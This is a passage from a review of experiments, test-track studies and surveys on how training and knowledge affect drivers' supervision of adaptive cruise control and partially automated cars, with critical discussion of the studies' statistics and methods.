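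It is also unclear whether the cue was absent. The paper's text describes stable conditions in which the automation cannot match the braking of the vehicle ahead. But the paper's diagram of the same event shows fog, and its caption describes the fog washing out the camera image, delaying the alert and leaving the driver little time. If the diagram only illustrates how an alert could be delayed, the explanation could still be right. If participants did drive into fog, the limits group was slower than the mechanism group even in the condition it had learned about. The explanation would then be wrong, and the result would be more discouraging for anyone who teaches limits as a list.

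The takeover times cannot settle the matter. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, 30 people in a Level 3 simulator took an average of 3.1 seconds to respond, and visibility had no significant effect on that time. Fog might therefore have had no detectable effect on the Japanese results.

A new experiment could test the explanation by giving half of each group a clear drive and the other half a foggy one. If drivers apply a rule only when something cues them to, the limits group should catch up with the mechanism group in fog. To find out whether structural knowledge adds anything, the researchers would also need a failure that neither briefing mentioned but that follows from how cameras work, such as low sun blinding the lens. The car would have to give no alert when this happened.

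## Experiments on teaching drivers the system's limits or their own duty

Few experiments teach drivers as much about sensors as the Japanese briefings did. *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers’ Understanding* (Zhang, Kim and Brennan, 2025) lists what earlier training studies covered: how to switch a system on and off, what its displays mean, what it can do and where it fails. None of the entries mentions how the sensors or software work. Experiments with this kind of training can show how well drivers supervise a car when they know its functions and limits, or their own duty, but not how it works.

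### Three descriptions of the same cruise control

Beggiato and Krems examined what happens to people's initial beliefs about ACC once they start driving with it. Beggiato's dissertation, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes* (2014), describes the experiment. Three matched groups of 17 people received different descriptions of ACC's limits. The correct description included the situations that ACC could not handle, the idealised one left them out, and the third warned of extra problems that never occurred.

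Everyone then drove the same 56 km of simulated motorway three times within six weeks, using an identical ACC. Throughout each drive, they also worked on a visual task unrelated to driving. Beggiato and Krems measured how often drivers completed it, reasoning that a driver who expects trouble will leave the task alone.

Drivers with the correct description did less of the task when a problem situation was developing. Those with the idealised description became aware of the problems only after meeting them, and did less of the task in similar situations on later drives. In this experiment, an accurate account of the limits was enough to improve the timing of drivers' attention, a benefit one might hope for from structural knowledge. The idealised group's improvement is harder to interpret because its members drove the same route each time, so they may have learned where on the road ACC failed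 rather than what kind of situation it failed in.

Trust in ACC rose steadily in the correctly informed group, even though these drivers saw it fail. Trust also rose among drivers warned about imaginary problems, though from a lower starting point. It fell in the idealised group and did not recover. The correctly informed drivers still put the task aside at the right moments as their trust grew, so higher trust need not mean worse monitoring.

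However, drivers tended to forget problems that they never experienced, and those who had expected imaginary problems were already less wary of them on the second drive. Forgetting a false warning is harmless, but drivers may also forget true warnings about rare problems, because they cannot easily tell the two apart.

The same thing happened on real roads. Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues (2015), in *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, had 15 people who were new to ACC drive a test car along the same route ten times over two months. All had read the relevant parts of the owner's manual at the start, yet limits they did not encounter tended to drop out of their mental models. Their trust levelled off after the fifth drive, when they had covered 185 km. If a particular failure occurred at random about once every 1,000 km, about 83 per cent of drivers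 would not have experienced it by the time their trust levelled off.

Beggiato recommends that cars remind drivers of the limits from time to time, for example on the dashboard display.

### Learning from the manual

In *Should I take over?*, Boelhouwer, van den Beukel and colleagues (2019) tested whether teaching drivers what a partially automated car can and cannot do helps them decide when to take control. They based the teaching material on owner's manuals. According to the review by Zhang and colleagues, it did not help drivers make these decisions.

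This result doesn't necessarily conflict with the benefit that Beggiato and Krems found. They measured whether drivers turned their attention to the road, whereas Boelhouwer and colleagues studied whether drivers took over when they should. The common warning in manuals that a system "may not" detect something gives drivers a good reason to look up from a screen, but they can't tell from it whether the car will cope this time. If they take over whenever a limit might apply, they will often do so unnecessarily, but waiting to see what the car does may leave them too little time.

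### Drivers with strong and weak mental models

Some of the best evidence that knowledge changes behaviour comes from an experiment at the University of Iowa. In *The Impact of Driver’s Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies*, Gaspar, Carney and colleagues (2020) compared 39 drivers who had a "strong" mental model of adaptive cruise control (ACC) with 39 who had a "weak" one. The strong group generally did better when ACC failed.

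The researchers formed the groups by giving 231 applicants a four-question quiz on ACC. Applicants who got three or four answers right could join the strong group, those who got none or one right could join the weak group, and the researchers excluded the 91 who got two right. They then widened the difference with training. The weak group learned how to switch ACC on, set the speed and switch it off. The strong group saw diagrams from the owner's manual and learned in detail what ACC does and where it fails.

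During a 20-minute practice drive, a researcher also answered questions, briefly for the weak group and fully for the strong one. For example, drivers in the strong group could learn that the radar detects only what is directly in front of it, so it may pick up merging vehicles late. The strong group therefore learned what the system does, what its limits are, and some of how it works, while the weak group learned little beyond the controls.

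A test before the main drive confirmed the difference. The strong group correctly answered 94 per cent of the questions about functions and 92 per cent of those about limits, compared with 79 and 47 per cent in the weak group. Most of the questions about limits were true-or-false, so the weak group did little better than guessing on them. Even so, 36 of its 39 members felt they now knew more about what ACC does and where it fails, almost as many as the 37 in the strong group.

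The main drive lasted about 40 minutes. These are the four events in which the researchers analysed drivers' responses:

| What happened | What ACC did | What drivers did |
|---|---|---|
| The car ahead changed lane, revealing a slow motorcycle | Ignored the motorcycle and sped up | Strong group more likely to switch ACC off; two strong-group and five weak-group drivers hit the motorcycle |
| The car ahead changed lane, revealing roadworks | Did not respond | All but one driver switched ACC off; nobody crashed |
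| The car ahead drifted towards the hard shoulder | Lost track of the car and sped up | Groups about equally likely to switch ACC off; one strong-group driver hit the car |
| The car ahead changed lane, revealing a vehicle doing 30 mph | Detected the vehicle and slowed down | Nine strong-group and 16 weak-group drivers left ACC on |

In the three events that ACC did not handle, strong-group drivers who switched it off tended to do so sooner, although the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). They also stayed further from the hazard (p = 0.04). Drivers with higher test scores switched ACC off earlier, but the scores explained only about 10 to 13 per cent of the variation in timing. There were three collisions in the strong group and five in the weak group, too few to show a difference.

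This is reasonable evidence that the strong group responded better, but not that structural knowledge was the reason. The researchers based the hazards on limitations in owner's manuals. Their test asked whether ACC detects motorcycles that are off-centre in the lane, reacts to construction cones, and may miss vehicles travelling much more slowly. The strong group answered nearly all of these questions correctly just before the drive, so they already knew about most of the problems they were going to face. Gaspar and colleagues write that these drivers seem to have extrapolated from their understanding to the events in the simulator, but drivers who had simply memorised the limitations would have needed little extrapolation.

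The event in which a car drifts towards the hard shoulder comes closest to testing whether drivers reason from how the system works. Someone who knows that the radar detects only what is directly ahead can work out that it may lose a car near the edge of the lane. Yet the strong group was no more likely to switch ACC off in this event, and its one collision with a car happened during it.

Experience is another possible explanation. Eighteen members of the strong group had driven a car with ACC before the experiment, compared with three in the weak group. Those with experience might have recognised sooner that the car was not slowing as it should, whatever the lesson had taught them. Gaspar and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the training from pre-existing differences.

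The drive was also a weak test of whether people keep watching the road. Drivers regularly had to change their speed or following distance, and a new hazard appeared every few minutes, so most were probably looking at the road already. The experiment therefore mainly measured how soon they realised that ACC would not respond to a hazard they could see. At the roadworks, almost everyone intervened, whatever they knew about ACC. Knowledge made more difference with the motorcycle, perhaps because drivers could see it and assume that ACC had detected it too.

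The strong group's response to the slow vehicle is some evidence against the idea that knowing more about a system makes people rely on it too much. These drivers were more likely to switch ACC off, even though it was already slowing the car. Braking themselves was a sensible precaution, because they had learned that ACC may miss much slower vehicles, were closing on one fast, and could not be sure ACC had detected it. It was not necessarily the better decision, since drivers who left ACC on were in no danger of hitting the vehicle.

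*Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2015) likewise found that ACC users' mental models influenced how they reacted to a failure, while their trust in the system had no effect. Both results suggest that it helps drivers to know what the car will not do, but neither shows that they also need to know why.

### Teaching the duty instead

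DeGuzman objects to teaching drivers the system's limits because there are so many to learn and remember. With Birsen Donmez at the University of Toronto, she compared a video about those limits with one about the driver's responsibility while using the system. The second video teaches role knowledge, which gives drivers far less to remember because their duty to watch the road is the same everywhere.

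In an online experiment, people watched one of the videos and judged dashcam clips, some of which called for a takeover. DeGuzman scored their willingness to rely on the automation with two measures from signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell situations apart from a general tendency to answer one way. Let H be the proportion of clips needing a takeover in which a driver would take over, and F the proportion of the other clips in which she would take over anyway. The usual formulas are:

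- sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- bias: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Suppose that before a lesson a driver would take over in 80 per cent of the clips that need it and 20 per cent of those that do not, and that after the lesson she would take over in 90 and 34 per cent. Her sensitivity is about 1.7 both times. She catches more of the dangerous situations because she has become more cautious, but she is no better at recognising danger. This is much like the Estonian students, who rejected more of ChatGPT's answers, both right and wrong.

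DeGuzman found few differences between the two videos in this experiment. The significant differences in the quantitative measures pointed to drawbacks of teaching limits. Interviews also suggested that the limits video might make people who had never used such systems less interested in trying them, which would be a form of disuse. Zhang and colleagues' summary of the online results describes the responsibility lesson as no less effective than the limits lesson at improving knowledge and encouraging appropriate intentions to rely on the system.

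People may not act in a car as they intend to after watching a video, so DeGuzman followed up with a simulator experiment. Drivers had a distracting task, and an attention monitor reminded them to watch the road. The responsibility lesson reduced the rate of long glances at the task (one of her measures of a long glance was three seconds or more), and drivers who received it took over sooner when a conflict with other traffic was developing. The limits lesson had neither benefit.

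These results are more relevant to monitoring than those from Iowa, because drivers had something else to look at. They suggest that a driver can supervise the car better without learning anything new about how it works. They are weaker evidence that the responsibility lesson works better than the limits lesson, because the true difference may be small even when only one lesson has a detectable effect.

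Telling people their duty has not always worked as well. In Bahner and colleagues' experiment, most of the students who received only a warning to cross-check AFIRA still overlooked the first fault it missed. Perhaps DeGuzman's lesson worked better because the attention monitor kept reminding drivers of what they had learned, whereas the students had to remember the warning through nine faults that AFIRA handled correctly. If so, the lesson might help less in a car without a monitor.

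### Higher scores and the same decisions

Zhang and colleagues ran two experiments, each with 60 people, for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity. The training covered ACC, partial automation based on a Hyundai system, and lane-keeping assistance, which steers the car back when it starts to drift out of its lane.

In the first experiment, three groups of 20 watched a video about what the systems do, how to operate them and where they fail. One group also learned about drivers' tendency to trust automation too much and lose track of the road, which added role knowledge. Another group took a quiz before the video, saw the correct answers and discussed its mistakes with a researcher. Some of these discussions briefly covered the mechanism, such as how reflections in bright sunlight make it harder for the system to detect lane markings.

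Everyone then drove through nine short scenarios in a simulator. They were told to switch a system on, and to switch it off when they reached a situation beyond its limits.

| | Video only | Video and driver issues | Video and corrected quiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on ACC, before and after | 70% → 82% | 75% → 86% | 62% → 91% |
| Score on lane-keeping assistance, before and after | 81% → 87% | 80% → 90% | 80% → 92% |
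| Score on partial automation, before and after | 60% → 75% | 65% → 76% | 64% → 80% |
| Average delay, for drivers who switched off after the limit arose | 9.8 seconds | 10.5 seconds | 11.1 seconds |

Scores rose in every group, and rose most with the corrected quiz. But drivers in all three groups made the right decision 68 to 72 per cent of the time, and neither these rates nor trust differed significantly between groups.

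The large gain from the quiz is weaker evidence of understanding than it seems, because the test after the video repeated the quiz questions and this group had already seen the answers. Some drivers may have remembered that a particular statement was false without understanding the system any better, which would explain why they drove no differently.

In this experiment, adding material on driver issues or corrected answers to a basic lesson did not improve decisions further. This does not show that training is useless, because every group learned about the systems' limits. Untrained drivers might have made the right decision only half the time.

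Drivers' responses depended much more on the situation than on the lesson. Drivers responded correctly to heavy traffic 98 per cent of the time and to a lower speed limit 92 per cent of the time, but only 48 per cent switched off lane-keeping assistance when the markings faded, and 43 per cent switched off ACC in a dark tunnel. Even the result for heavy traffic may have little to do with knowledge of ACC. Drivers took an average of 19 seconds to respond after the traffic came into view, so many may have waited until they would have braked in any car.

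The tunnel is a strange test of understanding because Zhang and colleagues programmed all the systems to work correctly throughout, even in situations that the lesson had described as beyond their limits. A few participants said afterwards that they had left a system on because they saw nothing wrong. A driver who knew that ACC measures distance by radar might also have doubted that darkness would affect it, though any camera working alongside the radar does need light. Leaving ACC on still counted as an error, so the scoring measured whether drivers followed the list, which is not quite the same as whether they could tell when the car needed help.

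The group that learned about driver issues did hold its lane more steadily. The standard deviation of its lane position was 1.17 feet, compared with 1.38 feet after the video alone and 1.46 feet after the corrected quiz. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the lesson made drivers more cautious. The difference from the video-only group was not quite significant in one analysis and borderline in another. Steady steering is also, at best, an indirect sign that a driver is supervising the automation.

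The second experiment taught all 60 participants the same content about functions, limits and driver issues, but varied how they learned it. Half learned from a video and half in a Hyundai on a test track, and within each half some watched a demonstration while others practised. On the track, the car came to roadworks and a sharp bend, where the experimenter explained why the driver had to take over.

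People who trained in the car gained more knowledge than those who watched a video. Again, no type of training led to significantly better decisions in the simulator about when to switch the systems off. Training in the car may have helped most in situations resembling those on the track, while the video may have helped across a wider range, but Zhang and colleagues consider this inconclusive. This pattern would fit the AFIRA experiments, in which students became more careful only about the kind of failure they had experienced.

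### Why knowing more can change so little

A driver who scores 75 per cent on a true-or-false test knows only about half the answers if she guesses the rest, because she will get about half of her guesses right. The video-only group scored roughly 75 per cent on partial automation, although that test also included some multiple-choice questions.

Knowing a limit is also only the first requirement. To anticipate a hazard that is not obvious, a driver must have learned the relevant limit, remember it while driving, recognise that it applies to the scene ahead, and be looking at the road. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chances of these are 50, 70, 70 and 80 per cent, and that they are independent. She will anticipate about 20 per cent of such hazards:

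0.5 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.20

If a better lesson raises the first figure to 65 per cent, the result rises only to about 25 per cent. Her test score would improve noticeably, but an experiment with 20 people in each group would probably be too small to detect the change in her driving.

Long lists of limits make the second step harder. Structural knowledge might help, because a driver who remembers that the radar detects only what is directly ahead need not memorise separate warnings about merging traffic, vehicles at the edge of the lane and bends. She might also be slower to forget a limit she has never encountered, because she would still have a reason to believe in it. The experiments on limits and duties tested neither possibility. Gaspar and colleagues came closest, but they combined their remark about radar with a detailed account of the limits.

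Drivers must also recognise when a limit applies. Chouchane and colleagues suggested that drivers do not use rules about limits when nothing on the road reminds them. That may explain why drivers responded poorly to faded lane markings, which are easy to overlook. It does not explain why most drivers who had recently seen a lesson covering poor light still left ACC on in the tunnel, which nobody could have failed to notice. They may have forgotten the rule, or remembered it but decided to believe what they saw the car doing.

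Experiencing failures can help drivers both remember and recognise a system's limits. In *Change in Mental Models of ADAS in Relation to Quantity and Quality*, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety had 16 drivers use ACC in a simulator over several sessions. According to ITS Digest's *Exposure to Edge-Cases Helps Drivers Use ADAS*, drivers who met both routine situations and rare ones that tested ACC's limits came to understand it better than drivers who met only routine ones. Such training could counteract the forgetting that Beggiato observed, but an instructor cannot stage every failure, and the study was so small that its results may not carry over to the road.

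A lesson about duty acts on the last step. If it makes a driver look at the road 90 per cent of the time instead of 80, she is more likely to notice any given hazard, including those that no manual mentions. She may still fail to realise that ACC has not detected the motorcycle in front of her. Knowledge of limits seemed to help the Iowa drivers with this. Uneventful driving may also weaken a sense of duty, as it does the memory of rare limits.

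## Test-track experiments with real cars

A driver can look straight at a stopped van and still fail to realise that her car will not brake for it. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) used a real car and objects it could hit to study how often this happens.

All 106 participants worked for Volvo, though not on automation. Each sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 that followed a robot-controlled car at about 70 km/h on a closed rural road near Gothenburg. For half an hour the XC90 steered and kept its distance almost perfectly. Then the lead car swerved out of the lane, revealing either a stationary inflatable dummy car or a full garbage bag about three seconds ahead.

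Drivers also had an earlier chance to see the object. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) analysed video of 76 of the drivers in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*. By their timings, the object came into view at a crest about 11 seconds ahead, and the lead car hid it again about three seconds later.

### Who heard what

Victor and colleagues ran three experiments, giving drivers more instruction each time.

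| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 30 | 16 | 60 |
| Instruction | Short text: the car can drive itself for the whole route, but supervise it | Two-page manual: the sensors have limits, so supervise continuously, as in normal driving | 30-minute class on duties and limits, with videos of drivers stepping in |
| Reminders | None | To watch the road | To watch the road; for half the drivers, also to hold the wheel |
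| Object | Car | Bag | Car or bag |
| Response of the XC90 | Braked and stopped in time | None | None |
| Drivers who hit the object | 0 | 5 | 16 |

The class taught functional, limitation and role knowledge. It told drivers that the car did not detect objects on the road, and a video explained what to do about an obstacle that the system had missed. It taught little structural knowledge. Drivers heard that the cameras and sensors had a limited field of view, which does not explain why they would miss something directly ahead.

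Some of the other messages suggested that the car did not need supervision. The text in the first experiment called the XC90 a "self-driving car", and the researchers told participants in all three experiments that they were studying people's experience of autonomous driving. Drivers who had just learned that they must supervise the car might have wondered how seriously to take that instruction.

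### Reminders and where drivers looked

Without reminders, 11 of the 30 drivers in the first experiment had at least one spell of more than eight seconds with their eyes off the road or closed. In the longest, a driver gazed at the centre of the steering wheel for 39.6 seconds. A car at 70 km/h covers about 770 metres in that time. Another driver was asleep when the XC90 reached the stationary car. When asked to press the brake after the XC90 had stopped, this driver pressed the accelerator.

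Only six of the 30 drivers steered away from the stationary car, and just one did so before the XC90 began to brake, two seconds from impact. Some of the other 29 might have avoided a crash even without the braking. In the third experiment, where the XC90 did nothing, more than half of the drivers waited until they were less than two seconds from the object, and most of them still avoided it.

In the second experiment, a researcher in the back seat watched the driver's face on video and triggered a dashboard message after any glance away of more than 3.4 seconds, or after 12 seconds of looking mostly elsewhere. No driver looked away for more than eight seconds this time, and the median share of glances away that lasted over two seconds fell from 11.3 to 7.0 per cent. Total time looking at the road rose only from 79 to 82 per cent, because drivers looked away more often but more briefly. These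 drivers had also read a fuller manual than the first group, so the reminders may not explain all of the change.

The difference was larger near the object. Between 15 and 10 seconds before reaching it, drivers in the second and third experiments had their eyes on the road 93 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent in the first.

### Twenty-one crashes

Yet 21 of the 76 drivers (28 per cent) in those two experiments hit the object. With a sample this size, the underlying rate could plausibly be from about 19 to 39 per cent.

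| Instruction | Required to hold the wheel? | Object | Drivers who crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | No | Bag | 5 of 16 |
| Class | No | Bag | 4 of 15 |
| Class | No | Car | 3 of 15 |
| Class | Yes | Bag | 4 of 15 |
| Class | Yes | Car | 5 of 15 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. The first two rows give the fairest comparison of the manual with the class, and they show almost no benefit from the class. But the groups were probably too small to reveal a benefit even if the class had halved the number of crashes. The experiments also cannot show how much either kind of instruction helped compared with none, because the XC90 braked for everyone who had only the short text.

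Requiring drivers to hold the wheel did not help either. Pipkorn and colleagues found that drivers who had to hold it typically began to steer 1.3 seconds before reaching the object, compared with 1.6 seconds for those who did not have to, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Seven of the nine people who crashed while under the requirement had their hands on the wheel in the seconds before the collision. The requirement might still help when a car suddenly steers the wrong way, since a driver already holding the wheel may resist by reflex.

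In the third experiment, eight of 30 drivers hit the car and eight of 30 hit the bag. All but one of the 30 who met the car tried to steer around it, so seven of the eight who hit it had acted too late. Five of the eight who hit the bag never steered. Some of them may have thought a bag was not worth swerving for, which would not be a reasonable judgment about a car.

### Watching and knowing that one must act

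During the last two seconds, all but one of the 76 drivers kept their eyes on the road, so researchers who score monitoring by gaze would have rated nearly all of them as attentive. Victor and colleagues conclude that looking at a threat is necessary but not sufficient, because the driver must also predict correctly whether the car will deal with it. They compare the driver and the car to two badminton players who each leave the shuttlecock to the other.

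Interviews with the drivers afterwards support this. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an analysis of the interviews, which found that 95 per cent of those who crashed had expected the car to act. In the third experiment, 11 of the 16 said they had realised too late that they needed to intervene. One remembered thinking at first that "it might handle this". A driver in the second experiment had read the manual's instruction to supervise continuously but still "did not know that I should act on my own".

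The drivers who crashed also reported more trust in the car to handle the situation, averaging 6.2 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.8 for those who avoided the object. When Pipkorn and colleagues divided the drivers by this rating, 21 of the 46 with high trust had crashed and none of the 26 with low trust had. High-trust drivers typically steered 0.8 seconds later than low-trust drivers, and a car at 70 km/h travels 16 metres in that time.

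But drivers rated their trust after the event, and those who crashed without acting may have reported high trust to explain why they hadn't acted. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore report that trust and crashing were associated, without claiming that trust caused the crashes. More than half of the high-trust drivers still avoided the object.

Watching and understanding are also harder to separate than the final two seconds suggest. In the third experiment, 38 per cent of the drivers who crashed had looked away at some point in the last five seconds, compared with 7 per cent of the others. Ten of the 21 who crashed in the two experiments said they had not noticed the object before the lead car swerved, though the video showed that they had looked towards it during the earlier glimpse. These drivers may have looked without taking in what they saw, and they had only three seconds to work out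 what the car would do.

Tivesten, Victor and colleagues (2019, *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*) searched the whole half-hour drive for warning signs in 54 of the participants. They found three patterns associated with crashing: looking at the road too little, responding slowly to the reminders, and concentrating gaze heavily on the road ahead. Looking too little was the most common, appearing in 70 per cent of the drivers who crashed. Drivers who stared at the road ahead would have received excellent scores for keeping their eyes on the road, which is a further reason to doubt such scores. However, the researchers already knew which drivers had crashed when they looked for the patterns, so the patterns need testing on new drivers.

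### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge?

Drivers had heard in class that the XC90 did not detect objects on the road, so they did not need to know how the system worked to predict that it would not respond to the bag. Eight of the 30 drivers who encountered the bag still hit it.

The stationary car required a little more thought because, although it was an obstacle in the road, the published outline of the class lists potholes, high kerbs and objects but doesn't mention stopped vehicles. One driver who crashed had expected the XC90 to cope because it had been braking for the lead car all along. A driver who knew how ACC filters out stationary vehicles would have had reason to doubt that inference from past performance.

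The crash rates were the same for the car and the bag. If a lack of structural knowledge had been the main cause, crashes might have been more common with the car, because drivers had to extend the rule to cover it, while the rule applied directly to the bag. The equal rates suggest that many drivers failed at something other than working out the system's limits, but this is weak evidence because the groups were small and the car was much easier to see.

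One possible explanation is that drivers forgot the rule, since up to two weeks passed between the class and the drive. They may also have remembered it but not thought of it in the three seconds available. Or they may have thought of it and decided that a car that had driven perfectly for half an hour would probably manage this too. Victor and colleagues favour the last kind of explanation, in which trust learned from driving overrides what people learned in class. The remark that the car "might handle this" fits it well, since that driver had considered that it might not.

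The published results include no test of what drivers remembered just before they set off, so they don't show which of these explanations is correct. They also don't show whether structural knowledge would have prevented any crashes, because no driver learned the mechanism. They do show that drivers can receive a correct and relevant warning, look at what it describes, and still not act.

Halfway through the second experiment, the XC90 slowly drifted into the next lane, and six of the 16 drivers did not correct it. Fifteen minutes later, five of the 16 still hit the bag. Like the students who supervised AFIRA, drivers may have learned only about the kind of failure they had experienced. Those who ignored the drift also had little reason to learn from it, because the car eventually returned to its lane without help.

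Drivers respond much better when the car clearly asks them to take over. Pipkorn (2020), in *The automation effect*, reports a separate track experiment with more advanced automation, which did not need supervision and asked drivers to take over shortly before a hazard became visible. All of them avoided it, and they drove much as they did when they met the hazard after driving manually. Drivers can evidently manage the manoeuvre when they know it is their job. But besides correcting their expectations, the request put them back in control before the hazard appeared, which a Level 2 car cannot do for an object it has not detected.

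### Crashing on a closed track

On a test track, researchers can let a driver hit an object, which would be unethical on a public road. They can also give every driver the same event at the same moment. The 21 crashes are therefore good evidence that this kind of failure happens in moving cars and not only in simulators, where nobody can get hurt.

These experiments are poor evidence of how often drivers fail to intervene in traffic. Participants knew they were in an experiment, and two researchers rode with them. Some of those who crashed said that hitting the object would probably not have been dangerous, and two of the five who hit the bag in the second experiment said they had chosen not to intervene. An owner alone on a motorway would have less reason to assume that someone had made the situation safe, and might also get a collision warning, which the XC90 never gave.

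Other features of the experiment may have made crashes less likely. Drivers had only half an hour to become complacent, whereas owners have months, and people probably try harder to behave well when researchers are watching. Nobody knows whether these influences cancel out. The 28 per cent figure is the share of drivers who crashed after a hazard appeared at very short notice, and it does not measure how often such hazards occur.

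Victor and colleagues also did not test how many people would have hit the object while driving the XC90 themselves. Some might have, with only three seconds' notice. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study that used other hazards, found that drivers began to respond significantly later under Level 2 automation than in manual driving. The automation therefore probably contributed to the crashes on the track, though this is not proven.

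### Training that did not match the car

Victor and colleagues gave drivers either an accurate account of the car's limits or none. In their study for NHTSA, *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021) deliberately told some drivers too much or too little about what their car could do.

The 96 participants drove a modified Infiniti Q50 with ACC and automated steering. For half, the steering kept the car centred and handled most curves. For the other half, the researchers added an error to the steering signal, so the car wandered between the lane markings and needed the driver's help on curves. Within each half, 24 drivers received training that described the better steering and 24 received training that described the worse steering.

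Russell and colleagues kept the structural content of their two training scripts nearly constant and varied the functional and limitation content. Both scripts briefly explained that a camera detects the lane markings and the curvature of the road, and that the system then makes small steering adjustments. The scripts differed in their descriptions of what the car could do. In one, drivers were told that they might have to intervene in rare circumstances, and in the other that they probably would have to.

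Participants first drove for about 45 minutes on public roads, which avoids some of the artificiality of a track. Drivers who had heard the more favourable description were more likely to have their hands off the wheel for most of a 15-second sample, whichever type of steering they had. The odds ratio was 3.1 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.0 to 9.3). The report's conclusion describes a ratio of this size as "three times as likely", but an odds ratio is not a ratio of probabilities. If 30 per cent of one group had their hands off the wheel, an odds ratio of 3.1 would imply about 57 per cent in the other, not quite twice as many.

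The effect was also only just significant (p = 0.048). In 129 of the 288 samples, drivers never took their hands off the wheel, and these samples were split almost evenly between the two kinds of training. The favourable description did not affect how much drivers looked at the road during this part of the study.

The description did affect where participants looked later, on a test track, where the researchers had them text, watch videos or simply drive. When the car steered well, those who had expected it to do so looked away from the road for an additional 6.4 per cent of the time, or about one second in every 15. The favourable description did not make people look away more if their car wandered. Drivers seem to have acted on the description only when the car's behaviour matched it.

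On the seventh of 12 trials, either a researcher steered the car towards the edge of the road with a second steering wheel in the back, or a car ahead swerved aside to reveal another that had slowed from 40 to 20 mph. The Infiniti gave no alert. Neither the training nor the quality of the steering significantly affected how soon the situation was over. This is unsurprising for the half of the drivers whose emergency involved braking, because the training had varied only in what it told them about steering.

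Several drivers watched the slow car but did not brake. They told the researchers they wanted to "see what the car would do". ACC slowed their cars, so no one was harmed. Drivers in Gothenburg who waited in the same way hit a stationary object. The two scenes look much alike from the driver's seat, but ACC may respond only to a moving vehicle. Drivers who do not know this can judge only by the outcome, and one successful wait gives them a reason to wait again.

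After the surprise, however, participants in the Infiniti became more careful. The odds of having their hands off the wheel for most of a sample fell by half, and the share of time they spent looking away from the road during the videos fell by 8 percentage points. This happened with every combination of training and steering, even though the researchers had told them that no further surprise was planned. Everyone experienced a surprise, so some of the change might have happened over time without one. Their ratings of trust in the steering did not fall significantly.

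## What owners know and how they use their cars

Most drivers in these experiments spent no more than a few hours in someone else's car. Owners choose their cars, mostly teach themselves to use them, and have months to form habits. Researchers use surveys and interviews to learn what owners come to believe, and cameras inside cars to record what they do. But researchers don't randomly assign owners to know more or less, so it is much harder to tell what difference their knowledge makes.

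### What surveys ask

For *Evaluation of Drivers' Mental Model, Trust, and Reliance Toward Level 2 Automated Vehicles*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) surveyed 357 owners of cars with Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, and 357 people who did not own one. They asked about the conditions in which Autopilot functions, drivers' physical readiness to take over, and monitoring. In a 2023 survey, 287 owners in China rated how far they agreed with 49 statements about their cars, including that the system can hold a set speed and that it may have difficulty in roadworks.

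Mohammad, Calvert and Hagenzieker (2026), in *I don't know if I use it*, analysed an earlier online survey in which 838 drivers answered the more basic question of whether they used ACC, lane-keeping assistance and lane-departure warning. Drivers could also answer "I don't know if I use it".

*Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, from the insurers' research body IIHS, describes a survey in which owners watched a video of a driver steering gently while the automation was on. The researchers wanted to know whether owners understood how their own systems respond. In response to gentle steering, Ford's and Nissan's systems stay on, while General Motors' and Tesla's stop centring the car in its lane. Electronic Design's *Study Finds Drivers Treat Partially Automated Vehicles as Self-Driving* reports on another survey, in which regular users said what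 they thought was safe to do with the automation on.

| Survey | What people had to judge | Kind of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | When Autopilot functions, how to be ready, how to monitor | Functional, limitation and role |
| Owners in China | What the system can do and where it has difficulty | Functional and limitation |
| Mohammad and colleagues | Whether they use a feature at all | Awareness of their own use |
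| IIHS, on steering | What the car does when the driver steers | Functional |
| IIHS, on activities | What is safe to do with the automation on | Role |

An owner who memorised the manual could do well on all of these surveys without knowing how the car detects anything. The surveys therefore provide much information about functional, limitation and role knowledge but very little about structural knowledge.

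Even so, many owners understood their systems poorly. Of the 287 owners in China, only 27 (9 per cent) understood both ACC and lane centring well. Another 56 understood ACC and the system's limits but not lane centring, 124 had moderate knowledge, and 80 had weak knowledge in all areas. DeGuzman and Donmez found in 2021 that 47 per cent of ACC owners held false beliefs about it, such as believing that it handles stationary vehicles without difficulty. In the Autopilot survey, owners understood the system no better than people without it.

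The scoring of the Chinese survey makes its groups harder to interpret. Owners rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree), and lost marks in proportion to their distance from the perfect answer:

score = 100 × (1 − average distance ÷ 5)

Someone who always leans towards the right answer but never feels sure picks 4 for a true statement and 3 for a false one. Each answer is 2 points away from perfect, so she scores 60. Someone equally unsure who always leans the wrong way scores 40. The score combines knowledge with confidence, so the middling group may include well-informed people who hesitate.

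Mohammad and colleagues found that about 6.5 per cent of drivers did not know whether they used ACC. (Their paper gives the number as both 54 and 56.) Fewer were unsure about lane-keeping assistance (31 people) and lane-departure warning (22). Among people who drove less than 5,000 km a year, 11 per cent were unsure about ACC, compared with about 5 per cent of the rest. Some of the unsure drivers may not have recognised the term, since carmakers sell ACC under several names. They could still have been using it daily and watching the road well.

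### Why the link between knowledge and trust is hard to interpret

In the Autopilot survey, people with better knowledge reported trusting and relying on the system less. DeGuzman and Donmez also found that, among people who did not own such a system, those who were better informed trusted it less. Among experienced users, however, knowledge of the limits did not significantly affect trust or intended reliance.

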